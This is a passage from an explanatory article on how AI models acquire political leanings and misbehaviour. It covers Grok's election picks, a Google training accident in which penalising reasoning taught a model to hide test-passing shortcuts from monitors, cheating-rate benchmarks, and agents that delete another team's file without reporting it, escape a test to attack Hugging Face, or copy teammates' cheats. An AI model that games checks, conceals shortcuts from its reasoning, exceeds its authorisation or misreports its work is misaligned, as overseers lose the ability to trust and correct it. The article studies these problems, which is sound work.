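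If so, the instructions that week led Grok to praise Hitler without teaching it to. It could already do so, presumably because it had been trained on a great deal of text from the internet, and its tone came from extremist users.

Instructions also steered opinions only crudely. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok and reported in September 2025 that the company's updates up to 11 July had moved its answers to the right on more than half of them. On about a third, mostly about social issues, the answers had moved to the left. In June, Musk had announced a plan to have Grok rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then retrain it on the result, which would count as teaching. But outsiders who test Grok see the combined effect of its training, its instructions and the web pages it finds.

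A test from October 2026 shows how hard it is to separate these. The research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in American elections, telling them to name one candidate and not to hedge. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) gives the wording. Both models could search the web, and each answered three times for each of 479 races. The table uses the Taiwanese journalist 林's counts from *AI也有政黨傾向？* (2026).

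| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Other candidate | 13 | 24 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |

When they chose a Democrat or a Republican, GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time. When Convovo turned off the search tool and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, while GPT did so in 43. The first result may therefore not mean that the two companies taught their models opposite politics.

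Grok's choices may have come partly from what it read while searching. Bot Mutiny reports that its search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) adds that the researchers noticed extra hidden instructions in some of Grok's requests. Training could still be involved, since a model may learn which sources to look for, and a model that refuses to answer may still have a preference. The second test also changed the search tool and the information about the candidates at the same time. Both companies' chat apps refused to answer the same question, so ordinary users may never see either bias.

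Models can also acquire political leanings that nobody intended. Antipov (2026), in *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники*, describes a political test that researchers gave dozens of times to 16 leading models. Fifteen consistently scored as left-libertarian, and reordering or rewording the questions made almost no difference. So many rival companies are unlikely to have all taught this deliberately. A more plausible cause is something they share, such as similar training text or ways of rewarding answers. A developer that wants a model with different politics therefore has to overcome an existing bias, though fine-tuning experiments suggest this is quite feasible.

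### A penalty that taught silence

Developers look for misconduct in the reasoning that models write before they answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident at Google that made such reasoning less informative. Google meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, such as passing an automatic check without doing the task, but by mistake the penalty also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning.

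Suppose, for example, that passing the check earns 1 point, honest work passes 60% of the time, and a shortcut always passes. Honest work then earns 0.6 points on average. A penalty of 0.5 for every shortcut would reduce its reward to 0.5, so training would favour honest work. But if the penalty applies only when the model writes about the shortcut, an unmentioned shortcut still earns the full point, and training favours taking shortcuts without mentioning them.

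Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, the model's use of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%, but features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 1,260 at the end for every 1,000 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from 112 to 459, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to 801. That is a drop of 10%, much less than 61%, so the model probably also wrote less about the shortcuts it did mention. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the lesson was working.

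Google also did a comparable run, close to a control, in which the penalty could not depend on the reasoning. In that run the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the model in the other run to stop mentioning them. The experiment was small and wasn't used in any model that Google released, so it is weak evidence of how Gemini behaves for the public. Dragan and Popa give it as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

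The accident resembles the example of the parent who stopped at red lights only behind other cars. Following either "don't take shortcuts" or "don't write about shortcuts" would have avoided the penalty. But the parent's lessons fit two rules equally well, whereas Google's penalty made following the wrong rule, "don't write about shortcuts", more rewarding than following the right one.

### How often agents cheat

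Every developer has a reason to teach its agents not to cheat, because customers want the work done, but the results differ enormously. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

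| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The small differences in the table mean little because the ranges of error are wide. The range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and the bottom of the table is too large to be due to chance.

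Some developers' models may cheat more because honest work is hard to teach and only a few developers have worked out how, or because those developers tried less. Differences between models from the same company suggest that effort, or at least priorities, matters more. Google's cheating rate fell from 62.8% of runs with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 8.0% with the later Gemini 4 Neon, and Anthropic's fell from 14.1% with Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5. Neither company needed a new kind of learner to improve that much. However, the models also differ in size and ability, and no company publishes how much work it put into teaching honest work. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes that the tracker will start a race to the top. If lack of effort is the main obstacle, the worst scores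 should improve quickly now that customers can see them.

OpenAI's experience in 2026 is the best evidence that alignment is hard to teach, even for a developer that tries. In July its agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while looking for the test's answers. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, and strengthened its alignment training and the standards that models have to meet. According to its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, it also introduced an alignment test that can block a model from internal use. Yet in late September Reuters reported that the company had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, weeks before its planned release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and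 had trouble keeping to what users had authorised.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November and has the lowest cheating rate in the table. This may be due to better teaching or to selection, since a developer that withholds its worst models will have better scores among those it releases. Turing planned to select child machines similarly. Selection is a sensible way to get a well-behaved machine, but it means that a good score for a released model doesn't show that its developer can teach good conduct reliably.

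### Beyond the test

Low cheating rates also depend on the test. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that in July 2026 all five models in a British government test of hacking skills cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. UK AISI, the government institute that ran the test, searches its records for rule-breaking with a language model, which misses some cases, so the institute treats its figures as lower bounds.

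Telling a model not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks with no warning, a short warning, or a long one that listed forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% with no warning to 8.5% with the long one. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the long warning, and in four models a warning increased cheating. When warned, the models also searched the web for answers less and probed the test's own software more. Most of the models could follow the rule when someone spelled it out, but their earlier training hadn't taught them to follow it unasked.

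Other participants can also influence an agent's behaviour, as they may have with Tay. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see one another's submissions. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. On a new problem with no submissions visible, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

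Gray Swan's rates may not apply to agents that work in teams. In networks of 256 agents, Vaid found that 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Rejecting a cheat did little to stop it spreading, because most agents copied one even when it was labelled "rejected". Agents can therefore learn ways to cheat from their team's record of rejected work.
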